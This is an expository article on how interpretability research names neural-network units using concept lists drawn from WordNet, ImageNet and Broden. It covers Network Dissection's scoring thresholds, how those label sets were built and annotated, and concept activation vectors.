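# WordNet and ImageNet Categories as the Concept Vocabulary of Interpretability

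## Units, concepts and labelled image sets

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Many of its methods assign words to internal parts of a network. A researcher records which inputs make a part active, then looks for the word that fits those inputs best, such as "dog", "wheel" or "striped". The word usually comes from a list that people drew up before anyone looked inside the network. For networks that process images, much of this vocabulary goes back to WordNet, a database of English words, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs organized by WordNet's nouns.

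A naming method that uses such a list can only assign words that are on it. If a network has learned a regularity that has no entry on the list, the method may find nothing interpretable, or it may assign a word that only roughly fits.

### Inside one classifier

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, for many of its experiments. The version trained on ImageNet assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 kinds of object, and the version trained on Places205 assigns it to one of 205 kinds of scene, such as a kitchen or a coast. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels. A channel applies the same small calculation at every position in the picture, producing a grid of numbers that are high where the picture contains whatever the channel responds to and low elsewhere. Each number is called an *activation*,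 and the channel is called a *unit*. Methods that use one number per picture take the average or the maximum of the grid.

Training adjusts all of a network's units together until its final answers are right. Some units end up responding to things a person would recognise, although no engineer assigned them to do so. In two earlier networks that Bau and colleagues use as illustrations, unit 13 responds to table lamps and unit 246 to bicycle wheels.

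*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything in a network that yields a single number for each input, including weighted sums of channels, such as 0.7 times channel 12 plus 0.5 times channel 40 minus 0.5 times channel 200. It is clearer to keep "unit" for one channel or neuron and to call the weighted sum a *direction*. The name comes from geometry. The 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at one position in the image are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, and a weighted sum of them measures how far the point lies along a line through that space.

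Directions matter because a network may spread a concept over many channels, so that no single channel tracks it. Still, there is some evidence that single channels are a sensible place to look. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of that last layer with 256 randomly rotated directions, which loses no information and lets the classifier work exactly as before. After the rotation, 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts matched at least one direction. That count includes only concepts on the researchers' list, so it doesn't show what else the random directions carry.

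A researcher can also look for a particular direction. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let an analyst specify a concept after a network is trained by supplying example pictures of it. A simple classifier then finds the direction, called a concept activation vector, that best separates those examples from other pictures. The method uses no dictionary, but the analyst still has to think of the concept first.

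### The pictures and the list

To learn what a unit responds to, researchers run a set of inputs, the *probe dataset*, through the network. If it contains no table lamps, a unit that responds to table lamps will look idle or seem to respond to something else. The *concept list* is the set of names the method can assign. Bau and colleagues took both from Broden, a collection of images with labels, most of them drawn pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts covering objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

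Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the procedure in a form that covers most methods of this kind. A unit is a function *f* that takes a picture to a number. A concept is a function *c* that takes a picture to a value between 0 and 1, the probability that the concept is present. Write *C* for the concept list and sim for whatever measure of agreement the method uses. The method then returns

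*ĉ* = the *c* in *C* for which sim(*f*, *c*) is largest.

A method that names each unit after its highest-scoring concept will name every unit, even when all the concepts fit badly. Only a score threshold allows it to leave a unit unnamed.

Yan and colleagues also prove guarantees about the result, which all assume that someone has already chosen the list of labels, *C*. With enough probe images, the chosen label fits the unit nearly as well as the best label in *C*. A further procedure produces a short set of candidate labels that contains the right one with a known probability, assuming the right one is in *C*.

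The mathematics also gives little reason to keep lists short. When sim is accuracy, the margin of error in their theorem grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. With the same probe images and a 5 per cent chance of failure, going from 1,000 entries to 80,000 widens the margin by only about a fifth. Labelling the images takes more work. Broden includes a label only if at least ten images illustrate it, and a rare or fine-grained concept can need many more before its score is informative.

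### WordNet and ImageNet

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985 as a dictionary that users could search by meaning instead of alphabetically. Its basic entry is the *synset*, a set of English words that share one meaning. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of "board", which belongs both to {board, plank} and to {board, committee}. The synsets do not explain the concepts; "they merely signify that the concepts exist", and the English-speaking reader supplies the rest. Links between synsets arrange the nouns in a *hierarchy*. One line runs from sugar maple to maple to tree to plant (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). The test for a link is whether native speakers of English accept a sentence of the form "an *x* is a kind of *y*". Both the entries and the hierarchy therefore rest on English usage. This is a reasonable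 basis for a dictionary, but WordNet's makers did not set out to answer whether it also provides a reasonable inventory of what a vision network might learn.

ImageNet attaches photographs to the nouns. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, which is a little over a quarter of the nouns. One branch, from a dog breed up to "animal", runs as follows, with each arrow standing for "is a kind of":

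husky → working dog → dog → canine → carnivore → placental → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal

The relation applies at every higher level, so every photograph of a husky is also a photograph of a canine and of an animal. ImageNet divides some subjects finely, and the 2009 version already had 147 categories of dog.

Most classifiers "trained on ImageNet" have used only a subset of 1,000 categories. The organisers of the annual recognition contest chose this subset so that no category is an ancestor of another, which means that a subset containing a breed of dog cannot also contain "dog". If a researcher used those 1,000 names as a concept list, a unit that responded equally to all dogs would have no exact match, even though WordNet includes "dog". A list can therefore lack a concept because of how its categories were chosen, as well as because English has no word for it.

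The same vocabulary can also be used both to train a network and to explain it. A network trained on ImageNet has learned to sort pictures by WordNet nouns, and a researcher may then explain it with a list made mostly of English nouns. One would expect many matches, at least in the later layers. Bau and colleagues also examined versions of AlexNet that had learned without human labels, from tasks such as restoring colour to grey photographs, and found many texture detectors in them but relatively few object detectors. They concluded that such training is much weaker at producing interpretable concepts. The number of matches alone cannot distinguish this conclusion from another reading, that such training does less to push networks towards the distinctions English nouns make.

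### Three meanings of "uninterpretable"

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts. The definition does not require a natural human description, so under it a network can contain concepts that are on no list and have no name in any language. "Uninterpretable" then covers at least three different findings.

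A unit is *unmatched* if no entry on the concept list reaches the method's threshold. This depends on the unit, the list and the probe dataset together, so a different list can change the result. A unit is *unnameable* if people look at the pictures that activate it most strongly and cannot say what those pictures have in common. This depends on who is looking, what they know and how long they try. A unit is *patternless* if its activity follows no consistent rule that anyone could find, whether or not the rule can be put into words. The extreme case is a dead unit, which does not respond to anything.

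Published work easily confuses these with one another. Bau and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with a set of human-interpretable concepts, which makes "uninterpretable" mean "unmatched". They acknowledge that if a unit matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks, "then it will not score well for interpretability". Na and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, studied networks that process text and called a unit non-interpretable when it was "not sensitive to any concepts at all". But they tested only whether an artificial sentence, built by repeating a single concept, activated the unit at least as strongly as the real sentences that had activated it most. A unit that responds to a particular sequence of different words would fail that test even though it follows a regular pattern. One explanation they offer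 for the failures, however, is that some units are dead, and dead units have no pattern at all.

The findings can differ widely. Suppose a unit in an image classifier activates on the patch of background visible between the legs of a standing animal. It does this consistently, for dogs on lawns and horses on sand, and does not activate when the animal lies down. A person who looks at fifteen of the images that activate it most strongly will probably be able to describe the pattern within a minute, though they will need a phrase rather than a single word.

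*Network Dissection* scores the unit by dividing the area that its active patches share with a concept by the total area that the two cover, and requires a score above 0.04. Suppose the active patches make up 0.5 per cent of the image area in the probe dataset, and three-fifths of this, or 0.3 per cent, is grass. If grass covers 10 per cent of the whole area, the score for "grass" is 0.3 divided by 10.2, or about 0.03. "Leg", "dog" and "horse" score lower because the patches lie beside the animal and barely overlap it. The unit is therefore unmatched, although it has a pattern that can be named.

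If a unit matches no listed concept, the list may have a gap, but there are other possible explanations. The unit may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Even if all of them are on the list, the unit can fall below the threshold because each accounts for only part of its activity. The unit's activity may also have no pattern.

### A missed concept and a wrong label

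A fixed list of concepts can lead to two kinds of error. The method can fail to find a match for a concept that a unit represents, as it did with the patch between the legs. It can also assign the nearest available label when that label is wrong.

Suppose some of the outdoor photographs in the probe dataset are replaced with indoor ones, so that grass covers 5 per cent of the area instead of 10, while the same invented unit's own figures stay unchanged. Its score for "grass" becomes 0.3 divided by 5.2, or nearly 0.06, and the method now reports a grass detector, although neither the network nor the concept list has changed. This wrong label is arguably worse than no match, since people are more likely to re-examine an unmatched unit than a grass detector in a network trained on outdoor scenes, where they would expect one. Because units can be mislabelled in this way, having few unmatched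 units does not show that a method's concept list is adequate.

Real labels show the same kind of mismatch, although it is often hard to tell whether the automatic label or the human one is right. In the fourth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, *Network Dissection* labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where the annotator had written "windows". A unit that detects stripes would overlap well with crosswalks, because crosswalks are striped, but the annotator could equally have failed to notice that the unit detects crosswalks.

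*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case because it tests the names given to neurons. Neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, a later image classifier, had two candidate names based on the pictures that activated it most strongly, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When tested, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26. Both names came from the neuron's own pictures, so short lists are not the only source of wrong labels. But with a fixed list, the right name may be unavailable, however carefully the researcher checks. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chest X-ray model in which a neuron labelled "lung opacity" responds to markings specific to one hospital, which a list of medical terms would be unlikely to include.

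Some imprecise labels are not errors. If a unit responds to huskies, "husky", "working dog" and "dog" are all true of its pictures, and choosing among them is partly a matter of taste. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about calling a feature a "borzoi detector". A label counts as wrong here if it would lead someone to expect the unit to respond when it doesn't, or not to respond when it does, as "grass" would for the patch between the legs.

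A unit that a method reports as unmatched may represent a concept missing from the list, a mixture of several concepts, or nothing consistent. The question is how often the first is true, and how often a missing concept goes unnoticed because the method labels the unit with a related word instead. The evidence comes from the history of the lists, what people see in unmatched units, experiments that change the list but keep the network, methods that find groupings before anyone names them, and languages and cultures that divide the world differently from English.

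## Where the labels came from

Each name is on a concept list because people judged that a word stood for a separate concept, chose to illustrate it, accepted or rejected pictures for it, and found enough pictures to keep it. For WordNet, ImageNet and Broden, those people were lexicographers, computer-vision researchers and paid annotators. Only Broden's makers intended their work to help explain neural networks.

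The three lists all use English words, but they are less closely related than their similar contents suggest. ImageNet took its categories directly from WordNet. Broden combined five smaller collections of labelled pictures rather than copying ImageNet's categories. ADE20K, the collection that contributed to the most categories, was linked to WordNet only later.

### WordNet's entries and senses

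Lexicographers at Princeton wrote WordNet's source files by hand, with help from two published thesauruses. By the early 1990s they had arranged about 95,600 words and fixed phrases into some 70,100 synsets. Miller and colleagues describe the meanings they collected as "lexicalized" concepts, those for which English already has a word or fixed phrase. By that definition, WordNet cannot have an entry for the patch of background between a standing animal's legs, because English speakers have no settled name for it.

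ImageNet's makers narrowed the material further by using only WordNet's nouns. WordNet keeps nouns, verbs and adjectives apart because its makers treated words as synonyms only if one could replace the other in a sentence. A list of nouns has "zebra" but not "striped", and "horse" but not "galloping", although stripes and gaits both show up in photographs.

The noun hierarchy also mixes everyday words with technical ones. Miller and colleagues trace "bronco" up to "entity" through thirteen entries, including "equine", "odd-toed ungulate" and "chordate". They then drop the words above "bronco" that have at most one sense in an ordinary dictionary, since such words are mostly technical. This leaves bronco, pony, horse, animal, organism and entity, a chain "much closer to what a layman would expect". A WordNet-based list therefore contains more distinctions than ordinary speakers make.

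Even professionals find it hard to split a word into senses consistently. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three lexicographers chose the WordNet sense of a word in context from the same list of candidates. All three picked the same fine-grained sense for only 35.5 per cent of 363 reviewed items, and no two agreed on more than 59 per cent. When the researchers merged the fine senses into broader ones, three-way agreement rose to 63 per cent. Agreement on ordinary text would be higher if the items sent for review tended to be the harder ones.

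Training does not seem to explain the disagreement. In *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues had about half a dozen equally trained annotators label a hundred sentences for each of ten words. Agreement was somewhat better for nouns and adjectives than for verbs, but it varied widely from word to word, and the number of senses to choose from did not predict how much the annotators agreed.

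This matters more for wrong labels than for missing concepts. If lexicographers cannot reliably distinguish two senses, a network that does not distinguish them has not failed to learn anything, and choosing one of the two names for its unit is arbitrary. Many nouns in image collections have senses that are easier to tell apart, though. For example, "board" can mean a plank or a committee, but the two look very different in photographs.

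### How ImageNet chose its nouns

The 2009 version of ImageNet covered 5,247 synsets in twelve branches of WordNet's noun hierarchy: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit. Mammals accounted for 1,170 of the synsets and birds for 872, together 39 per cent of the total, while furniture had 197. Clothing and buildings then had no branches of their own, though the collection later quadrupled in size.

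Deng and colleagues wanted fine-grained categories, although they knew that people don't usually name things that way. An earlier collection took its labels from an online game in which two players tried to type the same word for a picture. The players mostly chose what psychologists call the *basic level*, such as "bird" rather than the narrower "sparrow" or the broader "vertebrate". Deng and colleagues considered this a weakness of the game and saw the more even spread of ImageNet's pictures across levels as a strength. It probably is a strength for training classifiers, but it also means that ImageNet's vocabulary follows a dictionary's classification more closely than it follows everyday speech.

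To find pictures, the team typed each synset's synonyms into several image search engines. They added a word from the parent category to some queries, so they searched for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using WordNets in those languages. The translations supplied more pictures for the English categories but no new categories, so a concept with a word in Chinese but not in English could not become a category.

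About a tenth of the search results were correct, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort them. Each worker saw the definition of a synset and a batch of candidate pictures, and marked the ones that contained the object. Narrow categories needed more votes than broad ones. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97 per cent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 per cent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. For some synsets, no picture got a majority of votes, and Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that those synsets were hard to illustrate with pictures. About a fifth of the synsets, including "two-year-old horse", ended up with very few images.

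When a separate group checked 80 synsets, they found that 99.7 per cent of the pictures belonged where the workers had put them. But workers could only accept or reject a picture for a category that WordNet already had, so this precision figure doesn't measure what the categories leave out.

The organisers of the annual recognition contest made further choices in selecting its 1,000 categories. In the first year they drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. In 2011, when the contest added the task of drawing a box around each object, they changed 321 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that were hard to put a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120, nearly one category in eight.

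For a later object-detection contest, the same organisers used broader categories. They started from the 1,000 categories, discarded those that did not suit the task, and merged many of the rest, so that the various species of bird became "bird". The resulting list has 200 mostly basic-level names, including "dog", which the first list lacks.

### The audit of the "person" categories

The full ImageNet also has a branch for people, with 2,832 categories and about 8 per cent of all the images. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), several of whom had helped to build ImageNet, examined these categories one by one in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. They first criticised the "stagnant concept vocabulary" of WordNet, which dates from the last century and still contained racial and sexual slurs. In 2009 ImageNet's builders had removed every synset whose WordNet definition marked it as offensive, but the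 definitions did not mark all the offensive synsets.

Twelve graduate students from four countries flagged any category that was offensive in itself or could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people, and the flagged categories held about 600,000 images. Yang and colleagues then asked which of the remaining 1,239 a viewer could recognise from a picture. Only 158 passed, less than 6 per cent of the original 2,832. They give "philanthropist" as an example of a word that can describe a person accurately but can't be verified by looking.

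The audit counted entries that should not have been in the vocabulary. It did not check whether WordNet lacks newer concepts, though the charge of stagnation might suggest such a gap. Surplus entries can mislead an interpretability method. If the pictures that searchers found for "philanthropist" mostly show older men in suits, a unit that responds to suits might score well on "philanthropist", and a researcher could report that the network has learned to recognise generosity.

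The contest's 1,000 categories mostly avoid this problem because they include only three kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But they lack "person", for the same reason that they lack "dog". People appear in photographs of all sorts of things, so a network may well learn to detect them, and a researcher using those 1,000 names could mislabel a unit that detects people as a bridegroom detector.

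### Broden's six kinds of concept

Broden's makers wanted it to cover more than objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method by largely the same team, lists the source of each kind of label.

| Kind of concept | Classes | Source of the labels | Average samples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
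| Objects | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | Generated by a program | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376, but the stated total is 1,197 concepts, perhaps because some words are counted in more than one row. A door, for example, can be an object in a room or a part of a cabinet.

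Scenes, objects and parts make up 93 per cent of the entries in the table, and textures and colours only 4 per cent. Yet Zhou and colleagues found mostly colour and texture detectors in the first two layers of AlexNet. The list therefore has few labels for the most common kind of unit early in a network. It also has few that would fit a unit there that responds to a particular curve or to blurred edges.

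The labels have different origins. Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part extended an older contest with 20 object categories, such as aeroplanes, cows and sofas. OpenSurfaces supplied material labels from consumer photographs. A program assigned every pixel one of eleven common English colour names, although speakers of other languages divide colours differently. The origins of the texture and ADE20K labels are better documented.

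### Forty-seven words for texture

Broden's texture names originated in a psychological study by Bhushan, Rao and Lohse, which produced a list of 98 English words for textures. In *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013), Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues cut the list to 47 to build the Describable Textures Dataset, a collection of labelled pictures. They removed "corrugated" because it described a surface's shape more than its appearance, and "messy" because it did not necessarily correspond to anything visual. They also merged words that seemed similar, such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed".

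*Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2015), a later and fuller account, adds that "corrugated" may also describe how a surface feels, and that "messy" is highly subjective. These are fair reasons to leave a word out of a test of texture recognition, but weaker reasons to think that no network would learn the property. Corrugated iron produces regular bands of light and shadow in a photograph, and a network trained on pictures of sheds could easily learn to detect them. Without "corrugated" on the list, a unit that detects these bands might match the listed words "striped" or "banded", which are only roughly right.

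The team also used the 47 words to find the images, entering them and related terms into Google and Flickr and downloading about 100,000 results. Crowd workers and then the researchers reduced these to 120 good examples of each word, 5,640 in all. Such a search would seldom find a texture that web pages have no word for. The dataset therefore narrows the probe images as well as the concept list, and few of its images may activate a unit that responds to an unnamed texture.

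### ADE20K's single annotator

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues wanted to label everything visible in the roughly 25,000 photographs of ADE20K, so they could not fix the list of classes beforehand. One expert annotator outlined each object, named it, and added any new name to a dictionary of those already used. The finished dataset has 2,693 classes of object and background material, such as "car" and "sky", and 476 classes of part. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2016) estimates that the annotator was still meeting a new class of object about once in every 300 objects outlined.

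A single annotator labelled the pictures to keep the labels consistent. To test that consistency, the same person labelled 61 randomly chosen pictures again six months later, again without a fixed list. On average, 82.4 per cent of the pixels received the same label both times. This figure measures picture area, so one large wall counts for more than a shelf of cups. The other 17.6 per cent consists of outlines drawn differently (5.7 per cent), objects named differently (6.0 per cent) and objects left out on one occasion (5.9 per cent). In the median picture, differences in naming affected only 0.3 per cent of the pixels. A few pictures raised the average, including one in which the annotator called the same large area "snow" the first time and "ground" the second.

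Zhou and colleagues also asked two outsiders with labelling experience to annotate 20 of the pictures. The first outsider's labels differed from the expert's on 58.5 per cent of the pixels, and the second's on 75 per cent. Most of the first outsider's difference came from objects that only the expert had outlined, which covered 35.8 per cent of the pixels. Different names accounted for 14.9 per cent and different outlines for 7.9 per cent. Excluding the objects the outsider had not outlined, the first outsider and the expert used different names over nearly a quarter of the remaining area. By the same measure, the expert's names differed from her or his own earlier ones over about 6 per cent.

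The evidence comes from only one outsider and 20 pictures, but it suggests that ADE20K records one person's vocabulary quite faithfully and that another person's would have been noticeably different. The missing objects may matter more for interpretability. If an annotator does not outline an object, its pixels count as wall or table, and a unit that detects the object will seem to respond to a small, oddly shaped part of the wall or table.

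In *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations*, Pont-Tuset, Gygli and Ferrari (2019) asked 124 people to click on whatever they saw in 15,100 pictures and type a name, with no list to choose from and almost no rules. A single annotator's labels covered 7.5 classes per picture on average, and five annotators' labels together covered up to 19.7. Part of this large increase probably comes from people naming the same thing at different levels of detail, since some knew breeds of dog and others makes of car. After cleaning, the labels yielded 4,020 classes. Pont-Tuset and colleagues call the usual practice of fixing a vocabulary in advance arbitrary, but they still assumed that every answer was an English word and kept only names that they could match to a curated hierarchy of physical objects. More annotators would help with objects that one person overlooks or cannot name, but not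 with a pattern that none of them thinks of as a thing.

### An annotator's notebooks

*Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012) is a rare account of how such names come about. Adela Barriuso owned a clothing shop in Palma de Mallorca and had no training in computer vision. She labelled pictures between customers, and had labelled more than 250,000 objects by the time she wrote the notes. She wrote them in Spanish, and Antonio Torralba, one of the researchers she worked with, translated them. The notes concern the SUN database, which is older than ADE20K. Barriuso is also a co-author of the ADE20K paper, which describes its annotator only as a single expert. She may be that expert, but the notes are not evidence about ADE20K's labels specifically.

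English was not her first language, so she kept notebooks of English words with their Spanish equivalents, arranged under headings such as "Kitchen", "Boats" and "Things". The words did not always match one to one. Spanish has separate words for a folding screen (*biombo*), a shower screen (*mampara*) and a cinema screen (*pantalla*), but her dictionary listed "screen" for all three. She already used "screen" for computers, so when she noticed the clash she invented three two-word labels, which in this case preserved the Spanish distinctions.

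For other choices, she followed her own rules. She labelled flowers in a pot "plant" and cut flowers in a jar "flowers". She labelled a cake under a transparent cover "container", because she never labelled what was behind glass. A researcher who later tests whether a unit detects cakes would count a correct response to that cake as a mistake.

The annotator left out objects she could not name. Her advice was to "pretend not to have seen them" and move on to another picture. Laboratories, restaurant kitchens and machinery gave her the most trouble. She could often see that something was a distinct object, and sometimes what it was for, but the task required a name. Concepts were therefore missing from the labels because of gaps in her vocabulary, regardless of how visible or common the objects were. She also tended to skip whole pictures with many unfamiliar things in them, so a probe dataset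 assembled this way would under-represent the scenes for which its concept list is weakest.

### Linking and merging the names

Zhao, Puig and colleagues (2017) made the first formal connection between ADE20K's class names and WordNet in *Open Vocabulary Scene Parsing*. They searched WordNet for each class name. If one synset had that name, Mechanical Turk workers checked that its definition fitted the labelled pictures. If several did, the workers chose among them. If none did, the workers looked through WordNet for the best match, and they could answer that nothing matched.

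Of ADE20K's classes, 3,019 had a WordNet synset. The published total is 3,169 classes, so if both counts refer to the same version, about 5 per cent had no match in WordNet. That small share is evidence against the idea that WordNet is badly short of words for everyday objects, but it covers only things that an annotator had already named in English. The 3,019 classes also shared 2,019 synsets. Many of them were presumably synonyms or variants of one another. Others may have been distinctions that the annotator made and WordNet does not, since workers told to find the best match will sometimes settle for a near one, an error people can make as easily as an automatic method can.

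Zhou and colleagues merged Broden's labels themselves, using simpler rules. They combined labels from different collections whenever the labels shared a synonym, so that every class corresponds to an English word. They excluded 29 synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", that were so general they would have joined unrelated things. They also ignored words for position, such as "left" and "top".

In their own example, a pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" becomes "cat", "leg" and, from the colour program, "black". All three labels are true, and pooling the legs of different animals gives "leg" far more examples. But the distinction between front and hind legs is lost, and so is the combination "cat leg". A unit that responds only to cats' legs will score lower on "cat" because it misses the rest of the cat, and lower on "leg" because it misses other animals' legs.

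Broden's minimum of ten samples per label removes names as well. In ADE20K, as in most exhaustively labelled collections, a few classes are very common and many appear only a handful of times. Broden has 584 object classes, some of them from Pascal-Context, while ADE20K alone lists 2,693 classes of object and background material. Merging synonyms must account for some of the difference, and the ten-sample minimum for much of the rest. A unit that detects one of the dropped objects will have no exact match in Broden, even though an annotator outlined and named that object.

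## How the labelled sets are used to name units and directions

Network dissection, for which Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, starts from a unit and searches a list of labels for its name. With concept activation vectors and probes, a researcher instead starts from a name and searches the network for a direction that tracks it. Compositional explanations also start from a unit, but the name can combine several labels. When the list lacks the right concept, only network dissection can visibly leave a unit unnamed.

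### Network dissection step by step

Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if it outlined one concept in an image, and they measure how well it outlines each concept labelled in Broden. This requires no further training of the network.

1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Pool these numbers across all the images and find the level *T* that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed. Each unit has its own *T*, so a weakly active unit keeps as large a share of its activity as a strongly active one.
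3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches *T*. The marked pixels are the unit's *mask*.
5. Score the mask against the labelled area of every concept, and give the unit the highest-scoring concept as its label if the score is above 0.04.

The score of unit *k* for concept *c* is the intersection over union:

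IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

Here *M*ₖ(*x*) is the unit's mask in image *x*, *L*꜀(*x*) is the set of pixels labelled *c*, and the vertical bars count pixels. The method sums these counts over all images before dividing, so each unit-concept pair gets one score for the whole dataset.

Bau and colleagues compare layers or networks by counting the different labels that a layer's units receive, which they call the number of *unique detectors*. Five units labelled "dog" add one to the count, even if they detect different things and "dog" is only the nearest label for each.

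Suppose a probe dataset has a million pixels, and a unit in a scene classifier responds to shop window displays. Its mask covers 5,000 pixels, or 0.5 per cent. The list includes "window" but not "shop window display". Pixels labelled "window" cover 40,000 pixels, and 1,500 of them lie inside the mask. The score is

1,500 / (5,000 + 40,000 − 1,500) = 0.034

and the unit gets no label. If annotators had outlined the displays, they might have marked 8,000 pixels, 3,500 of them inside the mask. The score for "shop window display" would then be

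3,500 / (5,000 + 8,000 − 3,500) = 0.37

Zhou and colleagues single out the bus and aeroplane detectors in two of the deeper networks as good because they score above 0.25.

The unit is also close to getting a misleading label. If its mask shared 1,750 pixels with "window" instead of 1,500, a difference of 5 per cent of the mask, the score would be 0.0405 and the method would report a window detector instead of leaving the unit unlabelled.

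Bau and colleagues, warning about concepts absent from Broden, write that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set". In the longer account, Zhou and colleagues write that the results depend on "the underlying vocabulary". The later wording is more exact, since more pictures of windows would not help with the shop displays unless someone also added a name for them. Both papers promise a larger Broden, but neither estimates how many units go unlabelled because the existing one lacks the right concept.

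### Concepts too large or too small to match

A unit can also fail to match a listed concept because the concept is too large or too small relative to the unit's mask. The overlap between the two cannot be larger than the smaller area, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger area, so the highest possible score is the smaller area divided by the larger. With a threshold of 0.04, or one twenty-fifth, a unit cannot match any concept that covers more than 25 times the area of its mask or less than a twenty-fifth of it.

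For a mask that covers 0.5 per cent of the image, this rules out concepts that cover more than 12.5 per cent or less than 0.02 per cent, even if the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one. The same formula gives the share of the mask that must fall on a concept before the unit gets the label.

| Area the concept covers | Best possible score | Share of the mask needed to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
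| 0.01% | 0.02 | Cannot reach it |
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 15% | 0.03 | Cannot reach it |

The threshold is lenient for a concept about as large as the mask, requiring only 8 per cent of the unit's strongest activity to fall on the concept. For a concept that covers a tenth of the images, as walls or sky might in photographs of rooms and streets, four-fifths of the activity has to fall on it. Wrong labels are therefore most likely for small and medium-sized concepts, while common, large ones tend to go unmatched even though the list includes them.

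The threshold excludes coincidence fairly well. If a unit's activity had nothing to do with a concept, about 0.5 per cent of the concept's area would fall inside the mask by chance, and the expected score would be at most 0.005, one eighth of the 0.04 threshold. A unit that passes nearly always has some association with its label, but the association may be indirect, like that between shop displays and windows.

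The threshold is set low partly because a unit's grid is coarse. Its enlarged patches are smooth blobs that cannot follow the outline of a bicycle or a chair leg, so even an ideal bicycle detector would score well below 1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters how many units count as detectors but does not change the ranking of the networks. This supports using the method to compare networks, but not drawing strong conclusions from the number of unmatched units in any one network, since that number depends on the threshold.

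The limits of 12.5 and 0.02 per cent are approximate because Broden combines collections with different kinds of label, and the sums for a concept include only images that have at least one label of the same category. When the method scores "striped", for example, it ignores every image without a texture label. If a unit's mask covers 2 per cent of the area of the texture images, instead of 0.5 per cent, the unit could match a texture that covers up to half of that area. The restriction is sensible, since nobody checked the street scenes for stripes. But it also means that if a unit responds to striped fabric in the texture images and to faces in the street scenes, the faces don't lower its score for "striped".

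The limits apply almost exactly to colours, because Broden's eleven colour names divide up the whole area. An average colour therefore covers 9 per cent of the area, and nearly three-quarters of a unit's mask would have to fall on that colour for the unit to match it. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels cannot have any detectors, however closely a unit tracks it.

Researchers still use these settings. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a detector counts as interpretable if its network dissection score exceeds 0.04. Of the 512 directions the method learned in ResNet-18, 407 passed and the other 105 were unmatched. The directions that passed received 269 different labels, 165 of which were scenes.

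### Concept activation vectors

A researcher who suspects that a network relies on a particular concept can test for that concept directly instead of searching for a name. This also works for concepts spread across several channels. Single channels do not always have the advantage that Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues found no such advantage in layers without a particular activation function (*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, 2022).

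In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim and colleagues test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network, and record the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary that separates the two sets in the space of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

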